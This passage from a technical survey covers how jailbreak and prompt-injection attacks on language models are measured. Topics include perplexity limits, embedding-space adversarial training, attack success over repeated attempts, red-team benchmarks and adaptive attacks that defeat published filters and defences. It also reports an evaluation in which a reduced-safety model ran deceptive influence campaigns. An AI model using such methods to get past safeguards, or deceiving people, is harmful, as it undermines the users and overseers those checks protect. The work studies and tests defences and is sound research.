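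The argument is valid, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one the field has drawn. It shows that researchers don't need a limit to define success. They may still need one to compare attacks fairly or to prove anything about a defence. The third premise also fails wherever harm depends on context, as it does for hate speech. And the usual definition of a jailbreak still limits what the attacker's text can mean, because the rewritten request must have the same intent as the original, though nobody measures this limit as a distance.

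If the argument is right, limits on edits should survive where the correct output does depend on the text. Robotics is such a case. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, attack vision-language-action models, which turn a written instruction and a camera image into a robot's movements. Their attacker is a language model that edits the instruction in a sequence of steps z and has to solve

$$\max_{\psi}\; J_{\text{atk}}(\psi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad B(z) \le B_{\max}$$

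Here ψ stands for the attacker's parameters, J_atk rewards disrupted behaviour and penalises visible edits, and B counts editing steps, tool calls or changed characters. Across six models, the edits reduced task success by 20.6%, made action sequences 55% longer and increased violations of safety and task constraints by 33%. Wu and colleagues justify the budget by noting that robot instructions are short and easy to inspect. But a budget on characters and steps still permits some edits that insert whole clauses, such as an extra constraint on the task. A robot that takes longer after such an edit may be following its new instruction correctly. Morris and colleagues found the same problem with synonyms.

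In prompt injection, the right action depends on what the user asked for, but the attacker doesn't alter that request. They add new text, such as a malicious email, which has no original version to measure a distance from. The attacker is restricted by where they can write, but Rando and colleagues count the text itself as unbounded here too.

### "Not making any progress"

Rando and colleagues treat the missing limit as part of a larger failure. Their paper's full title states that adversarial machine learning for language models "is not making any progress". They argue that its problems are now harder to define, solve and evaluate than the image problems, which are still unsolved, and they warn that another decade of work may produce little. They find that researchers have trouble specifying what the attacker may do in five of the six research areas they examine.

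They trace several difficulties to this. Gradient search works much worse on free text than on pixels because it must search a practically endless set of discrete strings, and human experts still find better attacks than programs do. Defenders mostly train models on known attacks or add filters whose security nobody can quantify.

The paper also presents four opposing views. One is the claim from the previous section that jailbreaks are easier to specify than image errors. Another is that layers of safeguards may make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that such layers protect users, but object that outsiders can't rigorously test systems that are complicated and secret. A third is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average, but reply that the worst case has barely improved, since most models still produce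 harmful output under attack.

The remaining view is that the pixel budget was a known simplification and that the field may now have moved on to the real problem. Researchers could set similar test problems for language models, such as jailbreaks in which the attacker controls only a fixed-length prefix, but they have mostly chosen not to. Rando and colleagues partly accept artificial limits. They recommend that each paper state whether it exposes a real vulnerability or tries to advance scientific understanding, and that papers of the second kind study narrow, formal problems.

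The paper's title goes further than its argument supports. Much of the evidence shows that nobody can measure progress against the worst case, which doesn't prove that there has been none. But the paper makes a good case for test problems, and a 2023 experiment shows what they can reveal.

In that experiment, Carlini and colleagues let the attacker control only 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens of a prompt to GPT-2, a small older model. They first used brute force to find token sequences that made the model produce a particular, very unlikely next token. They then ran two leading attack programs on the same task, knowing that a solution existed. One program solved 11.1% of the cases and the other 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%.

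The same two programs had succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid toxic output. Without the test, that low rate could have been mistaken for robustness. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better attacks would break such models, and by 2025 an attack based on random search had succeeded on 98% of harmful requests to a version of Vicuna.

### A limit on improbable text

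That 98% comes from Boreiko and colleagues, whose threat model for jailbreaks sets an artificial limit on how improbable the attacker's text may be. This limit is consistent with the argument against distances, because measuring improbability doesn't require an original text for comparison.

They measure it with an n-gram model, which predicts each token from the N − 1 tokens before it by counting how often sequences occur in a large body of text. Theirs uses pairs (N = 2), counted in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and forum posts. If C is the number of times a sequence occurs, the probability of a token w_n after the preceding tokens S is

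$$P(w_n \mid S) = \frac{C(S, w_n)}{C(S)}$$

They add one to the count of every pair, so that a pair missing from the data has a tiny probability instead of zero. The perplexity of a window of W tokens is then the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities:

$$\text{PPL}_N = \left(\prod_{n=N}^{W} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid S)}\right)^{\frac{1}{W-N+1}}$$

With token pairs and a window of 8 tokens, the product has seven factors. The threat model permits a prompt only if the perplexity of every window stays below 38,276 as the window slides along the prompt. Boreiko and colleagues chose this threshold so that 99.9% of windows from natural text would pass. They also tried longer sequences, but these separated attacks from natural text less well because many ordinary ones never occur even in a very large collection of text.

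Suppose a common pair has a probability of 1/100 and an unseen pair one in a billion. If k of the seven pairs in a window are unseen, the product of the inverse probabilities is 100^(7−k) × (10⁹)^k = 10^(14+7k). The perplexity is the seventh root of this product, 10^(2+k), so each unseen pair makes it ten times larger.

| Unseen pairs in the window | Perplexity | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
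| 0 | 100 | Yes |
| 1 | 1,000 | Yes |
| 2 | 10,000 | Yes |
| 3 | 100,000 | No |

An attacker can thus use two very strange pairs in a window if the other five are ordinary. As with a pixel budget, attackers may use the whole allowance, and in practice they do. On Llama2-7b, for example, the strongest attack originally produced text with a median perplexity of about 12 million. After Boreiko and colleagues redesigned it to meet the limit, the median was 36,045, just below the threshold.

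The rest of the threat model is conventional. The attacker sends a single message, cannot remove the provider's safety instructions, and may have full knowledge of the model. Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten open models with 300 harmful requests. The table gives average success rates.

| Attack | How it produces text | No limit | Limit applied to the same texts | Attack redesigned for the limit |
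|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Random search over added tokens | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| GCG | Gradient-guided search over added tokens | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| AutoDAN | Genetic search with a language model | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the request | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| BEAST | Samples added text from a language model | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The limit completely stops the existing version of PRS, but it lowers the redesigned version's success rate by only seven percentage points on average. Testing only the existing version would therefore make the limit seem more effective than it is. The redesigned version loses the most on Llama2-7b, where its success rate falls from 0.82 to 0.63. On the newer Llama3.1-8b, it falls from 0.97 to 0.96.

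Attacks designed to write fluent text, such as PAIR, are far weaker even under a limit that favours fluent text. Attacks could not be compared this way while each paper reported its own mix of success rate, fluency and compute.

A stricter threshold helps more. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered it until only 95% of natural text would pass, PRS's success rate on Llama2-7b was about 25% at most in a test with 50 requests. But a provider using this threshold would turn away a noticeable share of ordinary users.

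Even the lenient threshold rejects many requests that aren't in English. Boreiko and colleagues translated their 300 requests and counted how many the limit excluded purely because of their wording. It excluded one request in English, 68.7% in Finnish, 51.7% in Czech, 37.7% in French, 29.0% in German, and none in Korean or Chinese. The text collection is officially English-only, and the limit excluded the most requests in languages that build many forms of each word.

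Long inputs may also be a problem, because every window has to pass. If 0.1% of natural windows fail and the failures are independent, a 1,000-token document, which has 125 non-overlapping windows, would fail about 12% of the time. Real failures probably cluster in unusual documents, which would lower that figure.

A defender can enforce the perplexity limit but not the pixel limit. Someone who receives a picture doesn't have the original, so they can't check whether it has been changed by more than 8/255, and the pixel limit remains an assumption about the attacker. A provider can compute the perplexity of any incoming prompt and refuse those above the threshold, so the perplexity limit is also a defence.

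The pair-count filter checks only neighbouring tokens, so unnatural text can still pass, and the redesigned attacks do so with common words in an order that makes no sense. The filter also allows persuasion and role-play in fluent prose. A full language model would judge fluency better, but in a test on Llama2-7b, PRS succeeded 62% of the time both with the pair counts and with filters based on that model's own perplexity, compared with 90% without a filter. Boreiko and colleagues prefer the counts because the counts give a text the same score whichever model is under attack.

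### Distances inside the model

Distance limits never disappeared from work on language models. They moved to places where the input is a list of numbers.

A language model begins by turning each token into an embedding, and an attacker with access to the model's internals can shift those numbers slightly, just like pixel values. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, use this to bring back the training method of Mądry and colleagues. If E(v_i) is the embedding of the i-th token, the attack replaces it with

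$$E(v_i) + \delta_i, \qquad \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } i$$

Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average length of the model's embeddings. At each training step, the program takes ten gradient steps towards shifts that make a harmful answer more likely, then adjusts the model to prefer a refusal under those shifts. They report that this training takes at least 299 times less computation than an earlier method that searched for actual text at every step.

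The shifted embeddings generally don't correspond to any token, so no user could type them. Training on them nevertheless protected models against attacks written in real text. PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against an earlier model trained on text attacks, but 10% of the time against a comparable model trained on embedding shifts. After training with a variant of the method, the small model Phi-3-mini resisted every attack in the main tests. Those tests used only 40 requests, so the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. The same fine-tuning without the shifts brought no gain in robustness, which supports the idea that the shifts themselves matter.

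Xhonneux and colleagues found that their protected models tended to refuse requests phrased like the training data, even harmless ones, and to accept the same requests in a different style. Changing the style replaces many tokens, which probably moves the input far outside the small region covered by ε.

This ε therefore doesn't describe any real attacker. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that an attacker who reaches a model through a text interface can't submit embeddings at all, and that shifts computed for one model don't carry over to another. Someone who has downloaded an open model can apply such shifts but has no reason to keep them small, and the embedding attack in the same paper doesn't limit their size. The radius is a training setting, and a larger one makes the model more robust but less useful.

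Researchers only partly understand why robustness to shifts in embedding space should carry over to text. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) prove a bound on the error under token attacks, and the bound falls as the training radius in embedding space grows. Their proof covers simplified linear transformers that learn regression tasks from examples in the prompt, so it suggests an explanation for chat models but guarantees nothing about them.

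*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) adds a second radius, which limits how far the weights on the training examples may shift. The shift is measured by a divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The model is trained against the worst weighting within that radius, so training concentrates on the hardest examples. This radius does not limit what an attacker may write.

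### Pixel budgets in multimodal models

Multimodal models accept images as well as text, and with the images the pixel budget returned almost unchanged. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the standard formulation with a separate budget for each kind of input:

$$\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon_i \quad \text{for each input type } i$$

They apply this condition both to attacks that cause errors and to jailbreaks. Of the 65 studies whose experiments they tabulate, 58 involve images or video.

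Recent papers, however, no longer share a single limit. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports its main results at 8/255, *VisInject* (2026) allows 16/255, and *GapAttack* (2026) allows 32/255, about an eighth of the brightness scale. Success rates under these different limits cannot be compared the way RobustBench entries can.

Even the smallest of the three is not quite invisible. The study of model confidence compared its altered pictures with harmless edits, using a measure of perceived difference on which identical pictures score 0. The attacked pictures averaged 0.067, compared with 0.006 for resaving a picture as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. The paper therefore does not claim that people cannot see the change.

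Whether a pixel budget is meaningful depends on who the victim is. In *VisInject*, a user uploads a picture they got elsewhere and asks an assistant an innocent question about it. The attacker controls only the pixels. The user will probably look at the picture, so a limit on visible change reflects the chance that the user notices the change. The correct answer also depends on what the picture shows, as it did for classifiers.

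When the user is the attacker, neither reason applies. So when Carlini and colleagues used images to make multimodal models produce toxic text in 2023, they set no effective limit. They started from random noise and succeeded every time on all the models they tested. They reported how much the pixels had changed only to show how easy the attack was, and wrote that there was "no inherent reason" to keep the change small. The budget that Jain and colleagues set for jailbreaks is therefore hard to justify as a description of the attacker, although it still lets researchers compare attacks.

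A pixel budget also leaves out a simpler attack on agents that act on what a camera or screen shows them, which is to add something the agent can read or recognise, such as a misleading sign. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tests these injections alongside faint noise within an ℓ∞ limit. A printed sign changes some pixels by most of the brightness scale, far more than any of these budgets allows, yet a passer-by may see nothing odd about it. The defender can't just train the agent to ignore all signs, because the agent has to obey some of them.

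## Effort as a budget: attempts, computing and working time

An attacker who may write anything can still run out of time, money or accounts. Researchers who have stopped limiting the text often limit the attacker's effort instead, by capping the number of attempts, the amount of computing or the hours of work. Any text is then a valid attack if the attacker finds it before the budget runs out, whereas the pixel budget divides inputs into permitted and forbidden ones.

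Under an effort budget, a defence fails with some probability that rises as the budget grows, whereas under a pixel budget a classifier either keeps its label for a given picture or doesn't. A success rate therefore means little unless the effort budget is stated with it.

### Success within k attempts

The simplest budget is a number of attempts, k, and the attacker wins if at least one of them succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

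$$P(\text{success within } k) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Even a small p doesn't protect for long. At p = 1%, an attacker has an even chance of success after 69 attempts.

Gray Swan, a security company, measured how often prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic released in late 2025, as the number of attempts increased. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If attempts were independent, each with a 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38.2% for ten attempts, which is fairly close to the measured rate, and 99.2% for a hundred, which is far too high.

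*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) attributes these figures to a coding test with an attacker that adapts to the model. But Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, the test report that accompanied the model, describes the series of 1, 10 and 100 attempts as part of Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, whose attacks are fixed. Thousands of expert red teamers, people who attack a system to test it, had developed attacks in an online arena, and Gray Swan selected those that worked on several models. Each attempt is one more ready-made attack, and the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts.

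The prediction for a hundred attempts is too high mainly because the formula treats all test cases as equally hard. If case i has its own success probability p_i, the average over n cases is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[1-(1-p_i)^k\Big]$$

Attacks on easy cases succeed within the first few attempts, so further attempts add successes only on the hard ones. For any number of attempts k above 1, a mixture of easy and hard cases therefore gives a lower average success rate than equally hard cases with the same mean per-attempt success probability p.

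A very crude mixture is enough to reproduce the Opus 4.5 series. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of cases and no chance in the rest. The average chance of at least one success is then 4.7% with one attempt, 34% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

An attack that succeeds on 63% of cases within a hundred attempts doesn't show that the remaining 37% are safe. If each attempt on those cases had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, they would add less than half a percentage point to the result at a hundred attempts, too little to notice. After 10,000 attempts, though, the attack would have succeeded on about 86% of all cases. Testing with only a hundred attempts per case can't distinguish a case that never fails from one that fails very rarely.

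Figures in Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 show that some scenarios are harder to attack than others. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts at prompt injection in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against an older model, Opus 4.8, 7.03% of all attempts succeeded. If the scenarios had been equally hard, Shade would almost certainly have broken all 40, meaning it succeeded at least once in each, but it broke 23. Against Opus 5, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. With equal difficulty, Shade would have broken about 27 scenarios, but it broke 13. In another test, which had 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer through its screen, about 15 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all in the same scenario.

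A company whose agents each meet an occasional attack needs to know the share of successful attempts, while someone worried about a persistent attacker with one particular target needs to know the share of broken scenarios.

The table compares measured results with the formula. Anthropic adopted the second benchmark, Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI), after its models reached or nearly reached the best possible scores on ART. All rows except the third are for models that reason before they answer.

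| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | Success if all cases were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| Opus 4.5, Shade, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 10.0% | 45% |
| Opus 4.5 without extended thinking, Shade, coding | 0.7% | 200 | 17.5% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI, July 2026 | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Opus 5, IPI, July 2026 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

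In the two Shade rows, the attacker could refine its attacks between attempts, which should push success above the formula's prediction. Success stayed far below the prediction, so the unequal difficulty of the cases must have outweighed whatever the attacker learned. In the last row, the gap is small because 15 attempts at a 0.2% success rate leave even most of the easy cases unbroken, and rounding also matters at such a low rate.

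Repeated attempts also increase the effect of a judge's mistakes, as when Best-of-N picks from thousands of answers. In 2025, Anthropic used a language model to grade attacks on agents that use a web browser, and acknowledged that the model might count failed attacks as successes. By July 2026, Anthropic had replaced the model with a program that checks what happened in the test environment.

### What one attempt is worth

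Two results for the same k are comparable only if the attempts are equally good. On the IPI benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time in July 2026 and 4.8% of the time in September. According to Anthropic's September system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the test had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks by then, and safety classifiers now passed some requests to an older model. Against Fable 5.1, the attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen.

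The attacker's skill matters far more. The same system card compares two versions of Shade, each given 200 attempts per scenario in the same 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5, the earlier version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and broke 27 scenarios. The later version, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% and broke all 40. An older model answered some of the requests sent to Opus 5, but Anthropic confirms that attacks also succeeded against Opus 5 itself.

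Both versions of the attacker had the same budget of 200 attempts, but one was about 34 times as successful per attempt. The difference came from training, which isn't included in the budget. Gray Swan trains these attackers on the same scenarios it uses in the test, so much of the effort comes before the first attempt.

A stronger attack within a pixel budget is a better measurement of robustness, but when the budget is a number of attempts, a developer can argue that a stronger attacker is a different threat. Anthropic makes this argument about the new version of Shade, which it describes as a stress test under a "highly permissive threat model" that it does not expect real attackers to match. Anthropic will still use the new version as its main coding test from now on.

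A prompt injector can also spread attempts over many victims. In Anthropic's example, an attacker sends one malicious email to a thousand inboxes, where agents summarise it for their users. If each copy had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 63%, although no user received more than one attack. Because the copies are identical, the real outcomes would probably be more extreme, with most emails failing almost everywhere and a few succeeding in many inboxes at once.

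### Computing cost

The number of attempts is a poor measure of effort for attacks that run on the attacker's own machine, where a program may test thousands of candidate texts before settling on one. Boreiko and colleagues therefore count the arithmetic operations needed to produce a jailbreak, which doesn't depend on the hardware. They treat this computational requirement, along with the perplexity limit, as a layer of defence in their threat model, because some attacks then need too much computation to carry out.

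In a test on Llama2-7b, the redesigned PRS attack succeeded equally often against the pair counts and against the model's own perplexity, but the two required very different amounts of effort.

| Filter | Success rate | Median operations per attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 3.42 × 10¹⁶ |
| Pair counts | 0.62 | 5.17 × 10¹⁶ |
| The model's own perplexity, by window | 0.62 | 2.34 × 10¹⁷ |

The attack needed about 4.5 times as much computation against the filter based on the model's own perplexity as against the one based on pair counts. The attacker can check a candidate against the pair counts by looking up numbers in a table, whereas checking it against the model's own perplexity requires running the model.

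Boreiko and colleagues argue that filtering by the model's own perplexity creates a false sense of robustness. Attacks then take more computing for the same protection, which might seem an advantage, but a researcher with a fixed amount of computing may give up before finding jailbreaks that exist. They prefer a threat model in which attacks take little computing, so that a low success rate reflects the defence rather than a tester who stopped too early.

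A provider may reasonably count the computing an attack requires as a layer of defence, provided that real attackers can't or won't use that much. This is compatible with testers needing attacks that use as little computing as possible, because testers are measuring the system's weaknesses and want to find every one they can.

On a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the attack that needs fewer operations would take about two minutes and the other about ten. The true times may be shorter, because the published operation counts don't account for the standard practice of storing and reusing intermediate results.

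A defense can be secure because attacking it takes too much work, and most of cryptography depends on this. A cipher's designer can typically double the work of a brute-force attack by adding one bit to the key, with almost no extra work for legitimate users. The perplexity filter, by contrast, multiplied the attacker's work once by a small factor, and the defender has no comparable way to keep multiplying it.

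### Is slower safer?

The same dispute arises over attempts. Many of Anthropic's products run probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. In the September tests, Anthropic found that probes cut the stronger attacker's success against Opus 5 from 90.93% of attempts to 18.21%. The attacker still succeeded in all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts. On average, an attacker would need five or six attempts where one had usually been enough.

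Narisetty and colleagues write that a defence that gives way under repeated attempts "reduces incidents; it does not bound them", and that its probability of failure climbs towards certainty. The ART figures they cite don't establish the second claim, since success reached 63% after a hundred attempts and would have reached 99% if every scenario had been equally difficult. But 63% isn't an upper bound, and the stronger version of Shade succeeded in every scenario.

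Anthropic replies that real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking and can't practise on it, and that every further attempt increases the chance of detection. The strength of this reply depends on a number that attack success rates leave out. Suppose that the provider detects each failed attempt with probability d and then bans the account. An attacker who keeps trying until they succeed or lose the account will succeed with probability

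$$\frac{p}{p+d(1-p)}$$

With p = 4.7% and equally hard cases, the attacker's chance of succeeding before a ban is 83% if the provider detects one failure in a hundred, 33% if it detects one in ten, and 9% if it detects half. At one in ten, an attacker who keeps trying until banned is slightly worse off than one with ten undetected attempts. If the attacker can open five accounts, however, the 33% rises to 87%, so bans protect a system only to the extent that new accounts are hard to get.

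The reply is most convincing for jailbreaks of a hosted model, where the provider sees every request and a forbidden one may be conspicuous. It is weaker for prompt injection, because someone who plants text on a web page doesn't need an account on the victim's system. They may be able to buy the same product, test the attack on their own copy and publish only the version that works. The reply doesn't apply to a model that the attacker has downloaded, because the provider can't see the requests.

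How much it helps to slow an attack down depends on the attacker. If someone sends a malicious email to thousands of people, cutting the success rate fivefold means roughly a fifth as many victims. But the same cut gives almost no protection to one targeted person if the attacker can try 200 times unnoticed.

### Threat models that name an actor

Developers of large models have responded by describing threats in terms of who might misuse the model and how much it would help them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, divides the arguments for deploying a model into two kinds. An inability argument relies on tests showing that the model lacks the dangerous capability. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model has the capability and relies on safeguards to keep threat actors from using it.

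The inability argument has no counterpart in image research. A classifier can always output the wrong label, so it needs a defence against every permitted input. If a language model can't help to build a weapon, it doesn't matter how easily a user can jailbreak it, at least for that harm. Robustness becomes necessary only once the model is capable enough, so a new model may need a defence that the last one didn't.

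Some capability thresholds are based on how much human work a model can replace. Anthropic has two for influence campaigns. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that normally takes several sophisticated actors. For Tier 2, it must be able to run deceptive campaigns from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, win people's trust, and change their long-term beliefs without their noticing.

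Anthropic had a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training run campaigns lasting several weeks on simulated social media. The model scored 29.5 out of 32 in one scenario and 28.5 in the other, within the range associated with Tier 2. Anthropic still classified the result as inconclusive because the scores were close to the test's maximum and Claude simulated the targets, so the test couldn't show whether the campaigns would have persuaded real people.

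Actor-based threat models fit the real concern better than a pixel budget did, but claims based on them are harder to refute. Anyone can check whether a picture is within 8/255 of the original by subtracting one from the other. But suppose a specialist breaks a model's safeguards after 80 hours of work, and the developer had promised protection against "moderately skilled" attackers. The developer can say that the specialist was too skilled to count, and say the same about the next one. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 about claims like this, which no counterexample can refute. A developer can avoid the problem by stating the attacker's skills, hours and money in advance, so that testers can hire someone who fits the description.

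### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The format predates its use in AI, and Google DeepMind takes its definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches one for a language model. The main claim is that the model, with its safeguards, does not raise the risk of a hypothetical large-scale harm above a set threshold. Developers then use threat modelling and expert review to break such a claim into smaller ones they can test.

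This main claim allows the safeguards to fail sometimes. In image research, one successful attack within the budget counts against the defence, whatever happens later. In a safety case, a successful jailbreak may be tolerable if the developer notices and fixes the problem before the risk crosses the threshold. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* assumes that this takes a month, which it describes as an arbitrary stand-in for the time a developer conservatively expects to need.

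A simple calculation with invented figures shows how the hours that red teamers spend could enter such an argument.

1. Red teamers attack the safeguards for 1,000 hours and find no jailbreak that works. If successes arrive at a constant rate, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 per 1,000 hours, because at that rate the chance of finding nothing would be only 5%.
2. The developer estimates that 50 people will try to misuse the model each month, for 20 hours each. Together they will spend 1,000 hours.
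3. At the highest rate compatible with the test, they will find about three working jailbreaks in a month.
4. Experts judge that one working jailbreak in a hundred would lead to the large-scale harm. The added risk is then at most about 3% before the developer reacts.
5. The developer compares this with the threshold. If it takes three months to react instead of one, the added risk is about 9%.

Red teaming alone could hardly make this number small. To show that the attackers would find fewer than 0.05 working jailbreaks in the month, red teamers would have to work 60,000 hours without finding one. A developer who wants a lower estimate will usually do better by reacting faster or making each jailbreak less useful.

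The developer can test some of the assumptions. It can check whether successes arrive at a constant rate by recording when red teamers succeed. The results with Shade suggest that the rate isn't constant, since some scenarios are much harder than others and attackers improve with training. The developer can also measure its reaction time by running a drill in which someone uses a new jailbreak without warning.

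Testing can disprove the assumption that red teamers are at least as good as real attackers, but it can't confirm it. If a stronger team succeeds where the first failed, the assumption was wrong, as a developer who relied on the earlier version of Shade would have discovered. If the stronger team also fails, a better team may still exist.

Laboratory tests cannot determine how many people will attack or how often a jailbreak would lead to disaster, and the final risk estimate is proportional to both numbers. If the developer has underestimated the number of attackers by a factor of ten, the risk is ten times as high as estimated, and ten times as much red teaming would be needed to make up for it.

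Published figures on effort are also hard to convert into hours. The system cards for Opus 4.5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 measure prompt injection mostly by attempts, scenarios and numbers of attacks. Gray Swan's selection of 1,130 attacks for the IPI benchmark in July 2026 doesn't show how much time people spent on failed attacks. A bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find weaknesses, could provide data on working time if participants logged their hours. Earlier Anthropic system cards included results from a live bounty on the latest model, but in July Anthropic was still setting up the one for Opus 5.

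The rule in the first step also applies to attempts. In September, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 as a browser agent with its strongest safeguards, making ten attempts in each of 110 environments. No attack succeeded. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. If the ten attempts in an environment tend to succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 110 trials, and the limit is about 2.7%. Both figures apply only to attacks like those in the test, which red teamers had developed against an older model, Opus 4.7.

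## What the attacker knows, and whether the attack adapts to the defence

A defence can look strong because the people who tested it didn't know how it works, or knew but didn't use that knowledge. To prevent this, image researchers adopted a threat model in which the attacker knows the design of the defence, and they came to expect every test to include an adaptive attack, which uses that knowledge. Language researchers inherited these rules but have only partly followed them.

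### Which secrets a defence may keep

Kerckhoffs' principle, from 1883, holds that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues applied it to machine learning in their 2019 guide, writing that nobody can reasonably expect a defence algorithm to stay secret, even from an attacker who can only send queries. A defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but the reverse doesn't hold.

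Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the attacker knows a cipher's design but not its key. Carlini and colleagues similarly let a defender keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn anew for each input qualify, because a leaked draw is useless for the next query. A fixed random vector added to every output doesn't qualify, because an attacker who knows what the output should have been can subtract it from the output they receive to recover the vector.

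The parameters of a large language model are hard to replace, because replacing them means training the model again. A secret written into a model's prompt is easy to replace but also easy to extract. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attacker that learned from each response. It extracted every secret from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, within ten rounds for two of the models. The only one of nine defence configurations that withstood the attacks was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it. It let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks, presumably because a program can easily search for a known secret.

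### The record of broken image defences

Image researchers learned to demand adaptive attacks by breaking one another's defences. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner defeated ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference, all presented as able to withstand white-box attacks.

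Seven of the nine defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. The usual attacks follow the gradient, so they fail if a defence makes it random, vanishingly small or impossible to compute, even though the adversarial examples still exist. Some defences cleaned each picture with a step that has no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the real cleaning step but computed the gradient as if the step left the picture unchanged, which is nearly true of a step meant to remove only faint noise. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, while staying within the limits each paper had set. The two defences that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients used adversarial training, and one of them was by Mądry and colleagues.

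*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defence papers with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then broke all thirteen of the recent defences they examined, most of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence, without adjusting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and needed no new techniques.

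Schwinn and colleagues report that adaptive attacks have broken more than 50 image defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in practice, but notes that it scales poorly and doesn't transfer between threat models.

### Twelve defences for language models

By 2025 most researchers who proposed defences for language models tested them against fixed lists of known prompts, or against generic attack programs that they hadn't adapted to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) called this worse than the practice in adversarial machine learning a decade earlier. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) had already shown the problem on a smaller scale that March, when it defeated all eight defences it tested.

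Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: white-box access, black-box access that includes the scores the model assigns to possible tokens, and black-box access to the output alone. At every level they assume the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works rather than how long it takes to break. They don't rule out defences that rely on computational difficulty, but they don't accept one that a cluster of ordinary chips can break within a day.

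"The Attacker Moves Second" tests twelve published defences from four families against attacks that use gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search run by a language model, or human attackers. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

| Family | Idea | Highest reported success of automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Added instructions stress the user's task or forbid harmful answers | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: at least 95%; RPO: 98% |
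| Training | The developer trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: 100%; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| Filtering | A separate model flags suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: at least 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| Secret knowledge | A hidden check shows whether a text has redirected the model | MELON: 95%; Data Sentinel: over 80%, on a different measure |

The figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests and models differ. PIGuard held up best among the filters, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro it cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that set an agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, because most of their attacks would have failed against such systems by design.

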